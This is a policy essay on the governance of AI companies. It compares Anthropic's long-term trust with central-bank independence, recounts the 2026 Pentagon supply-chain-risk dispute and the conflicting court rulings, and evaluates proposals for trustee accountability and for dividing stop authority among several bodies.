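Democracies already give some unelected people a great deal of power. Central bankers, for example, can make mortgages more expensive without asking voters. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when this is acceptable. The usual case for an independent central bank is that politicians want low inflation in the long run but are tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Voters can therefore get what they want more reliably if the bank sets rates instead of politicians.

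Tucker sets several conditions for insulating an agency from day-to-day politics. The table paraphrases the main ones and applies them to Anthropic's trust.

| Condition | Central bank | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is clear enough to monitor | Mostly met, often with an inflation target of 2% | Not met: nobody can measure the long-term benefit of humanity |
| The public broadly agrees on the goal | Mostly met | Partly met: people want to avoid disaster but disagree about how much to give up for it |
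| Those in charge would otherwise be tempted to break their promises | Met | Met, because profit and competition reward haste |
| The agency's tools will probably work | Mostly met | Uncertain: a new chief executive may not make models safer |
| The agency does not make major choices about values or about who gains and loses | Partly met, since interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently | Not met |
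| Elected legislators set the task and oversee the work | Met | Not met |

The trust clearly meets only one condition, the need to protect a promise from the temptation to break it. But Tucker wrote about state agencies, and a private trust does not exercise state powers. The trust's defenders can say it uses rights the company's owners freely created, as a family trust that controls a newspaper might. That is a good answer to a shareholder who dislikes the trust's choice of director. It is less convincing when the trustees say they act for humanity, because humanity did not appoint them.

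Central banks also have to explain themselves. Britain's government sets the inflation target, and the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. The bank publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee voted. Ben Bernanke testified to Congress twice a year as chairman of the Federal Reserve, but he has no similar duty as one of Anthropic's trustees.

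### What employees can fairly claim

Employees know the work, and they lose their jobs or reputations if it goes badly. Dahl made a related case for workers in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), arguing that if people should help govern a state because they must live under its rules, workers should help govern a company for the same reason.

German law gives employees part of what Dahl wanted. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, the staff elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The chair can cast a second vote to break a tie, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides can't agree on one. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, staff representatives could have heard the case against Altman and answered it before the dismissal, but they could not have decided the matter alone.

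Employees' claims are open to doubt because of their motives and their small numbers. An employee with $5 million of shares loses $1 million if dismissing the chief executive cuts the share price by a fifth, and that loss could easily outweigh a sincere worry about safety. Others may owe their careers to a founder. Employees are also only a few thousand well-paid people, a very small part of the population that would bear the consequences of a dangerous model.

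Money does not always decide what staff do, though. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They were helping a competitor, and OpenAI had just announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The signers may have cared more about the issue than their colleagues did, so the brief may not show how other staff would act.

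Employees therefore have a strong claim to be heard and to have some votes, but a weaker claim to make the final decision on risks to outsiders. Their claim also rests on what they know and what could happen to them, so each employee should have one vote, however many shares they hold.

### Investors who knew the terms

Fried and Reiter object that "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up for the mission. "Self-appointed" is a fair description of trustees who choose their own successors, but investors in Anthropic's listing could read in the prospectus that a trust would elect most of the board. If the trustees force out Amodei and the shares fall, these investors will lose money in a way the prospectus allowed for.

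This reply works only for terms that investors could see. As of early October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and investors cannot consent to a clause they have never read. Some shareholders also never chose their shares. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, by the software company AllMind (2026), notes that SpaceX entered the Nasdaq-100 share index on 7 July, 25 days after it listed. Savers whose pension funds track that index became part-owners of SpaceX automatically.

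Investors knowingly bought shares with limited votes, which also weakens their own claim to decide, since they cannot fairly demand control they did not buy. They can lose no more than they paid for those shares, while someone who lives near a power station that an AI-assisted attack disables has no such limit on their losses and received no dividend.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

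An elected government seems to have the best claim to decide, and the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tests that claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts in it.

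American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see what the department asked Claude to do nor switch the model off.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

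Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

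Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

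### Two courts, opposite answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and gave her main ruling on 27 August. A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

| Question | California, August | Washington, September |
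|---|---|---|
| Why did the department act? | To make an example of a company that had criticised it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice and a chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Was this the kind of risk the law covers? | No | Yes |
| Position afterwards | Still in effect when the Washington court ruled | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

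Lin found that the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude inside military systems. Its remaining claim was that the department could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. She held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the constitutional protection of free speech. She also noted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

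The Washington majority saw a genuine military problem. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's order describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. The majority also wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

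Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not a supply chain risk under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse expects it to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

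### What an election entitles a government to do

The government's best evidence is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on.

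This is a strong reason for the department to buy from someone else, and voters can hold a president responsible for that choice. It does not explain why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts. A group of former national security officials made much the same distinction in a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law. They accept that the government may prefer another product but deny that it may punish Anthropic for its beliefs or threaten punishment to make it comply.

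An election therefore gives officials a good claim to decide how the military fights and to propose rules that bind every company. It gives them a much weaker claim to single out one company for refusing a contract, unless a law clearly allows it and the company gets a hearing. The two courts disagree on whether that happened here. Until a higher court rules, it would be wrong to treat the dispute as either proven abuse or an ordinary purchasing decision.

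The officials also demanded fewer restrictions on AI. The chief executive was more cautious than they were, contrary to the assumption behind many proposals for public authority over AI companies. If the same officials had held a golden share or the power to approve Anthropic's chief executive, they could have privately pressed for a more agreeable one. Anthropic could fight the designation because it was public and rested on laws with conditions that a judge could check.

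The federal government has other ways to apply pressure, and could take a leading model off the market within days without a licensing law. According to AllMind's account, the government directed Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic publicly disputed the reasons for the order, but disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the controls 18 days later.

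The courts were slower, and Anthropic waited 27 days for the preliminary injunction and six months for Lin's main ruling. It was able to wait, but a smaller company that depended on government contracts might have given in by the first Friday.

The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These figures measure trust and do not establish who has the right to decide, but they suggest that the public would be suspicious of a decision by either.

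### Did one man's conviction explain the refusal?

*The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, by Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA (abstract on LexBlog), compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the Pentagon. OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had the most elaborate arrangements for protecting its mission, while Anthropic, whose arrangements were simpler, did. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form", citing Amodei's willingness to risk the company.

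The timing supports him, because the trust's appointees did not become a majority of Anthropic's board until 14 April, so the trust could not have ordered or overturned the refusal in February. But two companies are a small sample, and the effect of people's convictions is hard to separate from the effect of a company's structure. People who set up a public benefit corporation tend to hire colleagues who share its purpose, and its legal form gives directors some protection when they turn down revenue.

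If Goldblatt is right, the public depends on the character of one person. Amodei's successor might agree to everything the Pentagon wants. Amodei himself might be equally firm about something dangerous, and a chief executive who defied a president would probably not give way easily to four part-time trustees. Under a trust, the public would still depend on character, but that of several people instead of one. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on the trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

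Goldblatt argues that structure can still expose a failure and attach consequences to it, so that outsiders can respond. For example, a company could promise that its directors will vote before it drops a published safety restriction, and that they will publish the result. With such a promise from OpenAI, outsiders would know whether its directors had discussed the Pentagon's terms.

### Making a trust easier to justify

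Federal judges are among the best-insulated officials in the United States. They serve for life, and neither Trump nor Amodei could dismiss Lin. Many people accept this because elected politicians appoint the judges, the laws they apply are public, they hear both sides and give written reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. Anthropic's trustees are similarly independent but have few of these safeguards.

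Publishing the trust agreement would be the easiest improvement. Investors and employees would know what they had agreed to, though the public would still have no say. Written reasons would help more in a dispute. The trustees could promise to explain any removal of a director within a fixed time, leaving out names and security details. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for decisions about models, under which the public would always learn that a record exists and what happened, while an independent supervisor would keep the evidence.

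One-year terms that colleagues can renew leave a trustee dependent on those colleagues. A single long term, like the eight years that members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve, removes that dependence. If outsiders appoint the trustees, the length of the terms also determines how quickly one outsider could gain control of the body. If a president appointed all five trustees to five-year terms ending at regular intervals, one seat would open each year, and the president could fill four of the five in a single four-year term. With ten-year terms, the president could fill only two.

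Having outsiders appoint the trustees would answer the complaint that the trustees choose each other, but people would then dispute which outsiders should do it. A president may want allies, and a scientific academy may prefer its own members. At Reuters, judges and press associations help choose the trustees, which spreads the power of appointment without giving it to a government. An AI company could let a scientific academy, a consumer group and its own employees nominate one trustee each.

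Court review is harder to arrange for a private trust, because judges mostly check whether trustees followed their own rules, and only someone with the right to sue can bring a case. At Anthropic, shareholders have that right and the public does not. The company could give an attorney general the right by contract, as the OpenAI Foundation partly has.

A legislature could go further and require every frontier company to have an independent body with certain minimum powers, leaving the details to the company. This would meet Tucker's condition that elected politicians set the task. It would also let politicians change the task later, and the next government might want trustees who help the military.

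### Dividing authority among several bodies

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes dividing the decision among several partly independent centres of power, each watching the others. Companies, governments, investors and business customers would demand to know who can stop a dangerous system, and would refuse money or contracts if they got no proper answer.

The plan would place a supervisor inside each company, with an employee's access and the authority to stop a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. All the companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, and no chief executive could dismiss a supervisor. Disagreements would go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Companies would have the right to a fast appeal,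 and only the independent body could extend an emergency stop.

The effect of dividing authority depends on how many bodies must agree. Suppose three bodies review a decision independently, and each has a 60% chance of voting to stop a dangerous one and a 10% chance of wrongly voting to stop a safe one. If one vote is enough to stop a decision, the bodies will stop about 94% of dangerous decisions and 27% of safe ones. If two votes are needed, those figures fall to about 65% and 3%, and if all three are needed, to about 22% and 0.1%.

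| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous decision | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 94% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree | 65% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 22% | 0.1% |

A single veto suits decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, because a needless delay does less harm than an irreversible mistake. The two-of-three rule is better for dismissing a chief executive, since a wrong dismissal can do lasting damage. Compared with a single body, the rule makes wrong dismissals much less likely and catches slightly more real problems.

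Three reviews would be worth little more than one if all three bodies relied on the same briefing from management, because a false briefing would mislead them all. Each body needs its own source of information, such as a supervisor inside the company for one and protected reports from employees for another.

The bodies also need protection from each other. A government that buys from the company, regulates it and can blacklist it is much stronger than any trust. A legislature could reduce the danger from such a government by giving safety powers to an agency that does not buy AI for the military, and by requiring a judge's approval before the government punishes a company for refusing a contract.

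Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge limits to their plan and disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for this kind of decision review. They accept that supervisors will depend on the companies for information. Their answer to who watches the supervisors is that "there is no last checker, only the next one". They would start with contracts, but they expect lasting oversight to need legislation, because a company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from a contract or move the work abroad.
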